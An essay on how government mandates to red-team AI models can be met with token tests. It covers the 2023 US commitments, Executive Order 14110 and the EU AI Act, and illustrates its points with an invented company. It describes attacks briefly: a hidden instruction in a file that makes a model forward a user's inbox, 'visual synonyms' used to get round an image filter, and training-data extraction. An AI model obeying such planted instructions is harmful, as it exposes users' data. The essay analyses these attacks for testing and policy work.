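# Checkbox compliance with requirements to red-team AI

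## What red teaming is and how governments came to ask for it

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm so that its developer can find and fix the faults. The testers may be people who type requests into a chatbot, or programs that generate thousands of such requests. Since 2023, both the United States government and the European Union have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to do this testing. The United States did so through voluntary pledges and a presidential order, and the EU through a law that carries fines. All of these requirements are open to checkbox compliance, which means meeting the wording of a rule with as little effort as possible, using tests that are unlikely to find anything serious.

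For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, successfully red-teamed GPT-4o in 2024 while preparing the model, which could listen to a user and answer aloud. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on it between early March and late June, speaking 45 languages between them. Ten people tested an early version that could handle only one exchange at a time, 30 tested a version with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two rounds. In the final round they used the voice feature in the iPhone app, as a customer would.

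In rare cases the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. This mattered because a system that can copy a voice from a short recording could help a fraudster impersonate the speaker. OpenAI trained the model on answers in a small set of preset voices, created with actors, and built a separate filter that checks the sound as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice is not one of the presets. The model still occasionally produces imitations, and OpenAI relies on the filter to stop them. The filter also ends some conversations needlessly, mainly when the user is not speaking English.

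In the system card, OpenAI attributes the discovery only to "testing". Three months later, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) credited it to red teaming. The paper also describes an earlier case in which testers of the image generator DALL-E got round its ban on sexual pictures with "visual synonyms", roughly, requests for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the ban before releasing the system. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which ran the tests, and companies naturally choose to publish their successes.

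A benchmark, unlike red teaming, is a fixed set of questions with a score. Anyone can put the same questions to two models and compare the results, or repeat them a month later. But a benchmark covers only what its writers thought to ask, and they are unlikely to ask whether an assistant starts to sound like the caller before somebody has heard it happen. Ahmad and colleagues accordingly find outside testers most useful where a system does something new and no reliable benchmark exists yet. The testers' findings can then become a benchmark. After the voice discovery, OpenAI itself chose a collection of recordings and scored its filter on them. The filter caught every meaningful deviation, and about 19 in 20 of its alarms were correct.

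An audit checks claims against a standard. An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run, with the staff and in the weeks it stated, and whether its procedures match a published norm. A red team has no such list, and it succeeds by finding ways to make the system fail. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of the research literature and six published exercises, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) repeat a warning from earlier writers that red teaming "is not an audit", and that organisations which treat it as one risk hearing less about their weak points. This is probably because people who expect a grade have reason to hide weaknesses. The survey also found no agreement on what a red-teaming exercise should cover, who should carry it out or what would count as success. Without that agreement, an auditor can confirm little more than that a test took place.

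The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was calling the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour the "red team" and those who represented the United States the "blue team". People in computer security borrowed the term for the practice of thinking like an attacker to find a system's vulnerabilities.

### Three requirements, 2023 to 2026

Some AI companies were red-teaming their models before any government asked. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. This makes it harder to measure what a requirement achieves, since a company that tests after signing a pledge might have tested anyway.

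The first request came from the White House on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a set of voluntary commitments (American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability signed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). All sixteen companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, but none faces a legal penalty for failing to do so.

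It is unclear whether the pledges still apply. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. One could argue that the EU's law has already ended the pledges, or that only an American law could. The administration that collected the pledges has left office, and its web pages about them are now archived.

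President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, to produce guidelines for AI red teaming, and required companies developing the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. The center also noted that the order's definition of red teaming was broader than the one security professionals use and did not strictly require an attack. A later order revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Another, which the Federal Register (2025) printed at the end of that month, instructed the new president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

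The European duty is the legally binding one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (companies that develop a model and place it on the market) to evaluate their most capable models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means testing a model under deliberate attack. The duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work.

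This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order changes, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported, but they left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Fines may still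 be some way off, because the Commission describes the AI Office's regular technical talks with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

### What counts as checkbox compliance

Any requirement to red-team raises three separate questions about a company: whether it tested, whether the test could have found serious faults, and whether it kept a record. In checkbox compliance, the company tested and kept a record, but the test had little chance of finding anything that mattered.

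Larkfield, an invented company, is about to release a general-purpose model that can read users' files, browse the web and send email for them. A law requires Larkfield to conduct and document red teaming. Three weeks before launch, it hires eight contractors for two days. They work in English through a plain chat window, with no way to attach a file or connect an email account. Larkfield instructs them to try prompts about weapons, self-harm and racial abuse. Its engineers have already trained the model to refuse these same topics, and it refuses nearly every time. The contractors log eleven bad answers, the engineers correct them, and a consultant writes a sixty-page report with dates, names, risk categories and a chart of refusal rates.

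The model also has a fault that none of the contractors found. If a file contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the model follows it. A tester with a file and an email account might have discovered this in an afternoon. Larkfield did test the model, and its paperwork is better than many companies would produce, but its contractors could not have found the fault however hard they worked.

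Real tests depend just as heavily on arrangements like these. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-4o system card that most of its formal evaluations for dangerous capabilities focused on text and images. An evaluation limited to text and images cannot detect a copied voice, because nobody hears the model speak. Other testers could find the copied voice only because OpenAI had given them a version that took in and produced audio.

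A company could also pay for a red-teaming exercise in good faith and still learn very little from it. Feffer and colleagues found that testers recruited from crowdwork sites or at public events, working against a time limit, tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to draw out of the model, so harder kinds may have gone untested. They looked at only a handful of published exercises, which is enough to show that this happens but not how often.

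How likely a test is to find serious faults depends on the kind of fault. Larkfield's contractors had a reasonable chance of catching racial abuse but almost none of catching the email problem. The likelihood also depends on which version of the model the testers had, what they knew, how long they had and what they could connect the model to. Ahmad and colleagues add that any such assessment goes out of date. Companies keep changing a model after its release, so a thorough test in March may cover little of the product that people are using in September.

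A company can test honestly and still miss a serious fault. Suppose a competitor of Larkfield's gives experienced testers ten weeks, the finished product, and accounts on all the services it connects to. They find no serious fault, but a user finds one half a year later. That company did more than tick a box. Red teamers can try only a sample of the enormous number of possible requests, so they will miss things. The signatories of the July 2023 commitments acknowledged that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming". A careless test can also stumble on something grave. The result of a test is therefore poor evidence of its quality, and judging the test requires looking at how the company set it up.

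This is a problem for people outside the company, who usually see only the record. Larkfield and its competitor could both truthfully report that they completed red teaming before launch and knew of no serious remaining problem. A reader could tell the two apart only if the reports included the kinds of details that Ahmad and colleagues suggest a developer might disclose, such as the versions tested, the dates, the areas covered and the testers' backgrounds. Those details would show that Larkfield's testing was limited to two days in a chat window, with no files.

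Checkbox compliance also differs from breaking the rule. If Larkfield had skipped the test or reported one that never happened, it would have clearly broken the law, and an inspector could have established that from timesheets and access logs. Instead, the company did what the invented law literally required. If that law had required testers to have every tool that a customer will have, the same two days of work would have violated it. A company's room for a token test therefore depends first on the wording of the rule, and then on whether anyone with the power to look beyond the paperwork does so. An official would not learn about the inbox by reading all sixty pages of Larkfield's report, but quite possibly would by using the AI Office's new power to obtain the model and trying it with a file and an email account.

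## Arguments that a mandate weakens or strengthens red teaming

Larkfield satisfied its invented law with two days of testing in a chat window, and people who distrust mandates expect most companies to do the same. Nobody has agreed what red teaming consists of, so almost any exercise meets a duty to do it. The developer picks and pays the testers, and decides what they may try and for how long. If they find something serious, the developer loses money and acquires a written record that others can use against it, whereas a minimal test costs very little. The official who enforces the duty reads a report and never sees the test. Critics conclude that a company in that position will choose the minimal test, and may stop doing any more thorough testing.

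People who favour a mandate focus on the companies that would otherwise test less. They expect a legal duty to set a minimum level of testing, give testers inside companies a budget and some standing, stop careless rivals from gaining an advantage, leave a record outsiders can check, and make somebody write the missing standards. Both sides are mostly predicting, because the EU's duty became enforceable only in August 2026.

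### How a mandate could produce thin tests

The lack of a standard is the best-documented part of the case that a mandate weakens red teaming. Under Executive Order 14110's definition, AI red teaming was a "structured testing effort" meant to uncover a system's weaknesses. Among other things, this definition doesn't specify what resources the testers need or what happens to their findings. Feffer and colleagues ask whether an activity described so loosely is "the stuff of policy", a practice concrete enough to build rules around, or "the stuff of vibes", a phrase better suited to rallying people.

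One survey suggests that red teaming had no settled method in 2024. It covered 104 papers on red teaming and the closely related practice of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In 20 papers people wrote the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from other AI models. In 14 a program kept altering a request until the model failed, and in 28 the researchers attacked one particular component, such as the training data. A company could use any of these methods and truthfully say it had done what researchers do.

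Experts have disagreed about whether a test they were watching counted as red teaming. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at DEF CON, a large annual security conference, took 50-minute turns attacking models from eight developers. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) from the research institute Data & Society, reports that some participants did not think the exercise was red teaming because the organisers had fixed its 21 challenges in advance. An inspector would therefore have trouble telling Larkfield that having eight contractors test a model through a chat window does not count.

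Still, a vague duty can be effective if a regulator or court is willing to rule that a particular test was inadequate, and professional opinion gives them a basis for doing so. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, 98% of whom agreed at least somewhat that leading developers should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. That result could support a ruling against a company that used no outsiders. But Larkfield did use outsiders, and the survey doesn't show whether two days is enough.

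Another worry is that the developer controls the test. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because its members have conflicts of interest, while an outside team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. All six published exercises in their study found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems that mattered, but the published accounts often gave too little detail to tell. Outsiders seldom get an independent assessment either. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that companies tend to hire contractors under nondisclosure agreements, test behind closed doors and describe the results in broad terms.

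However, developers have their own reasons to test well. A model that insults customers or leaks their data is a bad product, and in two of the six exercises red teaming lasted six or seven months before release, although no law required any. Developers also know their models best. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company's own staff are uniquely placed to do elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities with tools, prompting or further training, because the best techniques differ between models and some are trade secrets. Excluding developers from testing entirely could therefore make the tests worse.

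Commercial motives give companies much more reason to guard against some harms than others, though. Larkfield would lose customers over the inbox fault. It would lose few if its model helped one satisfied customer break into a stranger's computer, because the harm would fall on the stranger. Economists call this a negative externality, and Schuett and colleagues give it as one reason why companies left to themselves will spend too little on safety. A mandate matters most for these harms, which companies have the least reason to look for.

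#### What a serious finding costs

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the incentives work. Larkfield can buy the thin test for €30,000 or a thorough one for €1 million. Its managers think there is a one in four chance that the model has a serious fault that only the thorough test would find. Finding it would cost €6 million in repairs and a delayed launch. Missing it would cost €20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, but only if the fault was discovered after release and people blamed Larkfield.

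On average, the thorough test costs €1 million plus a quarter of €6 million, or €2.5 million. The thin test costs €30,000 plus €5 million (a quarter of €20 million) times the chance that the fault comes to light. The two costs are equal when that chance is about one half. If the managers think it is lower, they will expect the thin test to be cheaper.

A law that fines companies for doing no red teaming wouldn't change the choice between the two tests, because both avoid the fine. But suppose the regulator can also fine a company €10 million for an inadequate test, and catches one such test in five. The thin test then costs €2 million more on average, and the thorough test becomes the better buy once the chance of being caught passes roughly one in ten. In this example, the mandate works only if someone can tell the two tests apart and penalize companies for the worse one.

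A written record of red teaming can create legal risk. If Larkfield's testers report the inbox fault in March and the company ships anyway, that report will be strong evidence for a customer's lawyer in September. A cautious manager might respond by fixing the fault, or by leaving email out of the testers' instructions so that the report never mentions the fault.

Many faults will probably come to light, because millions of people use these models and outside researchers attack them constantly. This favours the optimists, but the consequences have been mild. Feffer and colleagues looked at what developers did after researchers told them about weaknesses, and found that most of the weaknesses had persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI made an attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data less likely to succeed, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after they had first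 told the company. If a company can leave a publicly known weakness in place without much trouble, it has little to fear from an undiscovered one. That evidence dates from 2024, and some harms may never come to light. For example, nobody might notice that a model gives slightly worse advice to one group of users, since each user sees only a few answers.

#### What the regulator sees

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not inspect all that work directly, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling it. Power argued that such checks can comfort everyone involved while revealing little about the work, and that they can fail in two opposite ways. In some organisations, the people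 who deal with the auditors have almost no contact with the people who do the work, which goes on as before. In others, staff reshape their work around the audit and start doing whatever is easiest to check.

Both of Power's failures could happen to red teaming. The first happened at Larkfield, where the consultant's sixty pages had no effect on the model beyond eleven corrected answers. A good company might suffer the other if its testers, who used to follow hunches for days and sometimes found nothing, now run ten thousand standard prompts because the report must include a number. Feffer and colleagues warn of something similar, that red teaming could shrink to "approval-stamping", in which a company offers the fact of a test as an assurance without explaining what it found or fixed.

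Regulators can do more than read developers' reports. The AI Office can now obtain a model and test it, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. But they also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that much of the relevant knowledge is still inside the companies. A regulator with the power to test a model but no staff able to do it will still have to rely on the developer's report.

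### How a mandate could produce better tests

A legal minimum does most for developers who are currently below it, and these are unlikely to be the best-known ones. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red teaming as already the primary way of testing AI models and a priority for AI companies. But a newer company with less money and no safety staff might skip it, and even a poorly worded law could change that if it carried fines. Two days of testing in a chat window would catch some faults that would be missed without any testing. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

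The danger is that companies already doing more than the minimum will cut back to it. Larkfield's competitor spent ten weeks on its test. If it learns that the regulator accepted two days from Larkfield, its finance director will question the need for the other nine and a half weeks. Whether the mandate improves testing overall then depends on how many companies raise their testing to the minimum, how many reduce it to the minimum, and which of them have the more dangerous models.

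Supporters of a mandate also expect it to give testers more influence inside a company. A tester who wants two more weeks and an email account is more likely to get them if she can tell her manager that the law requires a proper test. Friedler and colleagues list a lack of resources, commitment or plans for dealing with the results among the reasons red teaming fails, and say that organisations must empower people to act on what testers find. A legal duty could help with all of this.

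The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a comparable case, American civil rights laws that banned discrimination by employers but were ambiguous about how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Some of these offices gave people inside the company a base from which to press for change, while others left hiring much as it was. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so the employers' own idea of compliance became the legal one.

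Her work supports parts of both arguments when applied to red teaming. A mandate would probably create jobs and budgets. Some of the people hired would be good testers with more authority than before, and others would be hired to write reports. If regulators then treated the existence of a red team as proof of adequate testing, companies would have little reason to prefer the testers.

A mandate could protect careful companies from losing customers to faster rivals. If two companies are close to releasing similar models, the one that spends ten weeks testing may lose customers to the one that spends two days. Schuett and colleagues note that a company which expects the winner to take the whole market might sacrifice safety to get there first. A rule that binds both companies removes the disadvantage of being careful. This is a strong argument for a mandate in principle, and a thorough company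 might lobby for one, but it works only if the rule holds both companies to tests of similar quality. If the law accepts a two-day test from Larkfield, a competitor that tests for ten weeks is still eight weeks or more behind. The careful company also remains at a disadvantage if its rival sells only in countries without the rule.

A mandate could also leave a record that outsiders can check. Feffer and colleagues found little to check in the six exercises they studied, because developers had no common rules for reporting. Only three exercises came with public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and only one with the full set of attacks, 38,961 of them. None gave the complete cost. They recommend regulations or shared guidelines that would get developers to report at least the resources they used, whether the test met goals set beforehand, what they fixed as a result,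 and what other evaluations they did. This recommendation is among their clearest support for government action, and it is more about reporting than testing.

Secrecy limits what such a record can achieve. Developers keep details secret to avoid giving attackers a list of methods that work or showing competitors how they test, and these are often good reasons. But much of the useful information carries little risk. For example, disclosing the number of testers and the hours they spent would not help anybody attack Larkfield's model.

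Finally, a mandate to red-team creates pressure to define red teaming. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on the practice, companies, academics and civil society groups all wanted a clearer definition, according to Feffer and colleagues. Even firms with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance. Feffer and colleagues take the number of interpretations as a sign that more guidance and requirements must come from above. Their survey therefore supports having some rules, even though it casts doubt on red teaming as a basis for them. These positions are compatible if standards are lacking partly because nobody has had to write them, but less so if testers do not yet know what a good standard would contain.

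### Precise rules or broad principles

Schuett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, address this difficulty. They compare a speed limit with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". The speed limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it allows, and a camera can enforce it. The instruction is a principle, and somebody has to judge each case, but it can cover fog, ice and roads not yet built, which a fixed number handles badly.

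Rules are cheaper to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty. But whoever writes a rule must know what good behaviour looks like, and the rule goes out of date as the technology changes. Companies may also treat compliance as box-ticking or look for loopholes. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars that limited their emissions during tests and emitted more on the road. Principles leave the company to work out how to comply, which makes sense when it knows more than the regulator and may encourage it to invent better methods. They also make violations harder to prove and shift some responsibility away from the people who wrote them.

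For now, the paper recommends that legislation, regulations and even voluntary standards set principles for red teaming rather than a detailed method, which could soon be obsolete. It argues that testing for the dangers of advanced AI depends more on judgment than on settled science. It sketches three versions of a requirement, and Larkfield shows how much depends on the choice between them.

The loosest mandate would require companies to test their systems with adequate methods, and whether Larkfield complied would depend on how a regulator interpreted "adequate". A somewhat tighter one would require red teaming by name, state its purpose, list the kinds of ability to examine, involve independent third parties and require companies to take the results into account when deciding on release. Larkfield would be in breach if the list included what the model can do with a user's files and accounts.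 The tightest mandate would prescribe the whole procedure. Larkfield would be in breach if the drafters had thought of email, but if they had written the procedure when chatbots could only hold conversations, Larkfield could follow it fully and still miss the fault.

One challenge in the DEF CON exercise was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Participants made more than 2,000 submissions, and over a thousand succeeded. Success is easy to judge in a challenge like this, and Friedler and colleagues say red teaming works better when the flaws are well defined. But the organisers had chosen the 21 challenges beforehand, so the exercise was becoming a benchmark and could not uncover a kind of failure that nobody had imagined.

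Testers cannot give a clear pass-or-fail verdict on many harms. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues sorted, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private information. A rule with a pass mark would suit the second kind of harm much better than the first.

Schuett and colleagues think that rules about what developers must report, unlike rules about testing methods, can already be quite specific, because the relevant categories are fairly clear and companies have reasons to withhold information. The most practical compromise between the two arguments could be to let the company design the test but dictate in detail what it must disclose about the design. Larkfield could still test for two days, but it would have to write "two days, no files, no email account"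 in a prescribed box.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described laws that require a company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. A government can instead tell a company which equipment to use or limit the harm it causes. Management-based food safety rules require a processor to work out where contamination could enter its production line, choose controls and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries where companies differ a great deal and the government cannot easily measure the results.

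That description fits AI well, since models differ and nobody can measure their safety directly. Officials need the plan because they cannot measure the results, but this also leaves the method open to abuse, since a bad plan with good paperwork is hard to spot. Schuett and colleagues also rely on officials' judgement. They assume that regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that regulators have or will soon have some of the expertise to do it. If that assumption fails, a broad principle is the easiest requirement for Larkfield to meet. Schuett and colleagues therefore pair their principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties and an urgent effort to hire and train officials, and they expect the rules to become more precise as good practice emerges.

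#### Recommendations from CSET and Data & Society

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reported that the participants agreed there were no best practices for red teaming. The center warns that people often hear "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee of safety.

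Several of CSET's suggestions would make a thin test easier to recognise. Testers could try the same attacks on a version of the model without safeguards to show how much the safeguards contribute. They could measure how much a request has to change to get past the safeguards, and compare the results between versions. The eventual aim is to tell whether one system was red-teamed better than another, which nobody can do reliably at present. CSET also wants testers to examine whole systems, including the services a model connects to, and a standards body to publish a list of good practices.

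CSET is cautious about legal measures. Making companies liable for the harm their models cause might lead them to test more, but the harm is hard to quantify, and liability might not improve transparency. CSET says narrower rules, such as those on harm to children or sexual images made without consent, may be more politically realistic. It also thinks developers may keep improving their tests for the sake of their products, even without outside pressure.

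In their recommendations for Data & Society, Friedler and colleagues assume that red teaming will never be sufficient on its own. They want it done alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. They also want outsiders to have open access to the system, the developer to state what the exercise cannot assess, and staff and money for dealing with the findings to be in place before the exercise begins. They say red teaming does not work as a "seal of approval", which is what it would become under a badly enforced mandate.

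In a later report from the same institute, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and three public events, and found that most red teaming of generative AI consists of prompting a finished model. They argue that testers should also examine the organisation that built it, as red teams do in other fields, where routine practice often causes failures. At Larkfield, that would mean asking why a company sold a model that reads email after testing it without any email. A mandate to "red-team the model" would not lead anyone to ask this. Examining the organisation is harder to require, though, and a company could turn it into a questionnaire.

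### Where the two arguments predict different things

Mandates that mostly produce paperwork should have different effects from mandates that improve testing. Some of these effects are visible from outside a company, and others only to a regulator or a researcher with access.

1. After a duty takes effect, the pessimists expect longer reports that still leave out the hours spent, the version tested and the tools the testers had. The optimists expect those details to become common, and expect most of the improvement among companies that used to publish least.

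2. Companies that tested thoroughly before the duty should keep doing so if the optimists are right. The pessimists expect them to cut back. If a rule required twenty days of testing, they would expect a great many tests to last exactly twenty days.

3. Under a mandate that works, more findings should have consequences that cost the developer something, such as a postponed launch or a feature left out. Under one that does not, nearly every exercise will end in a release on the planned date. A date that does not move is weak evidence by itself, because some models will have no serious fault and some developers will start testing early enough to repair what they find.

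4. Suppose skilled outsiders re-test a model after the developer has completed the required exercise. The pessimists predict that they will quickly find serious faults within the area that the developer claimed to cover. The optimists predict that this will get harder from one year to the next. This is the most direct test of the disagreement, and it needs the kind of access that the AI Office can demand.

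5. The pessimists think that a company's test depends on what officials check. Testing should then improve where an authority examines models itself and stay much the same where it collects reports, even if the two laws have identical wording. The optimists expect some improvement under both, because budgets, written standards and the end of the rivals' head start should have an effect even when no inspector comes.

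## The 2023 White House commitments and executive order: the least they would accept

The fictional law in Larkfield's case required only red teaming and a record of it. The American texts of 2023 were longer and in places more demanding. The voluntary commitments named dangers that testers should examine, and Executive Order 14110 required some companies to report test results to the government. Even so, a company could have met the wording of both with about seven person-days of testing, and the wording of the order alone with no testing.

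### The red-teaming commitment, clause by clause

The first of the eight commitments opens by promising "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". "Internal and external" is the firmest phrase in it, because a company that used only its own staff would plainly have broken its word. "Models or systems" is looser. The model is the part that produces the answers, and the system is the finished product, including any files and accounts the model can reach. Because of the "or", Larkfield could satisfy this wording by testing only its bare model in a chat window, and then sell a product that reads email.

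The main promise comes a few lines later in the July 2023 text, where companies commit to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. A company could meet that description on paper with one afternoon of testing, since the commitment sets no minimum for hours, testers or tools. It does not cover models used only in-house, and it does not define "major". It has no deadline. In its introduction to the document, the White House wrote of making products safe before the public gets them, but a company that ran its tests a month after launch would not have broken the commitment itself. Companies also did not promise to act on the findings, so Larkfield could discover the inbox fault, record it and ship anyway.

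The regime has to include "drawing on independent domain experts", meaning people who know a dangerous subject such as virology. This is valuable because a general tester who gets a recipe for a toxin from a chatbot can't tell whether it would work. But either three months of testing or one telephone call could count as "drawing on" experts. And since the text doesn't define "independent", a consultant whom the company chooses, pays and binds to secrecy might qualify.

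Companies also promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects when designing the regime:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- harms to society such as discrimination

The item on tools matters for Larkfield, whose undiscovered fault was in how the model used email. A manager who had signed this list would have had trouble defending two days of testing with no email account, so on this point the pledge requires more than the invented law did. But signers promise only to give these subjects attention when they design the testing, and a plan with a thoughtful paragraph on each arguably keeps that promise.

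The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which limits the five subjects to those "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is sensible up to a point, since a company that makes only an image generator has little reason to check whether the model can copy itself. But the company decides what is relevant, and it may decide before anyone has tested whether, for example, the model can help somebody make a toxin. Under the September text, red teaming should also be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies negotiate their own contracts, so a clause restricting outsiders' access to a model could become a reason for testing less.

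Two of the commitments concern disclosure. In the first, companies promise to publish their red-teaming procedures. In the sixth, they promise reports that should include the results of "adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A procedure might be to hire outside experts to test for weapons and bias, and a result would be that the experts got usable instructions in three attempts out of forty. A company that published only the procedure would keep the first commitment but break the sixth. A company could keep both and still withhold a good deal, because the wording doesn't cover results from tests run for other purposes, such as research. Companies may also withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. That exception is fair, but each company decides for itself when it applies.

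Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough. They therefore turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. Three concern red teaming: whether a company does it internally, whether it does it externally, and whether it covers the listed risks. The pledge doesn't mention hours or tools, so no indicator covers them. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the signatories.

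### Which releases the pledges cover

The July text applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it says includes GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. In September the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", probably for the benefit of new signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce. Few people expected those companies to overtake GPT-4, so under the July wording their promises might have covered none of their own models.

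Suppose there were an agreed scale of overall model power, though none exists. The best model any company has released scores 100, and Larkfield's best scores 70. Each row of the table starts from these scores.

| Larkfield's next release | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| A flagship scoring 110 | Covered | Covered |
| A flagship scoring 85 | Left out | Covered |
| A small, cheap model scoring 60 | Left out | Left out |
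| The existing model, now connected to users' email | Left out | Left out |
| A model scoring 105, while Larkfield keeps one scoring 120 for its own staff | Covered | Left out |

The last row comes from a difference of one word. The July text compares a new model with those that companies have *released*, while the September text compares it with the best that the company has *produced*. Under a literal reading of the September text, a company could take its public releases out of scope by keeping a stronger model unreleased, though the drafters probably didn't intend this.

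The table also assumes that "current" means current at the time of each release. If it means current when the companies signed, the July wording covers every model better than those of July 2023, which now include many ordinary products. Neither document makes clear which meaning applies, or whether the original seven companies moved to the September wording.

The small model and the email connection are the most troubling omissions, because a cheap model may reach more people than a flagship and a connection to email can create a new danger. In April, Dataconomy (2025) reported that Google had released the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without a safety report. If "current" means current at release, the commitments probably did not require one, because Google's more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro was already out.

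Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to excuse. Google made it free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025, with no information about safety testing. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, called it arguably the most capable model from any company, which would bring it within the scope of the pledges on nearly any reading. Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no safety report because the company regarded the release as "experimental". That reason makes sense only if an experimental release is not a "major" or "significant" one, and the pledges define neither word. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government. A report appeared three weeks after the release, and Fortune quoted Google as calling any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".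 Google could argue this because the sixth commitment has no deadline. The dispute was about publication, and Google may have tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

### What signatories have said about the pledges since 2025

The companies wrote that they "intend" the commitments to last until similar regulations come into force, which is weaker than a promise. The EU's AI Act overlaps with the pledges on testing, but it does not obviously cover substantially the same issues as the eight commitments, which also include research on climate change and cancer.

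Public statements by two signatories suggest that they considered the pledges still in effect in 2025. In March of that year The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website. The company appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that it still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. Google's denial a month later also implied that it had commitments to keep. At the end of August, after the EU's duties had begun to apply, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, but the statement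 named only those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Neither company argued in these replies that the pledges had lapsed. But two companies are a small sample, and a company risks very little by saying that a pledge stands when nobody can enforce it.

### What the executive order required

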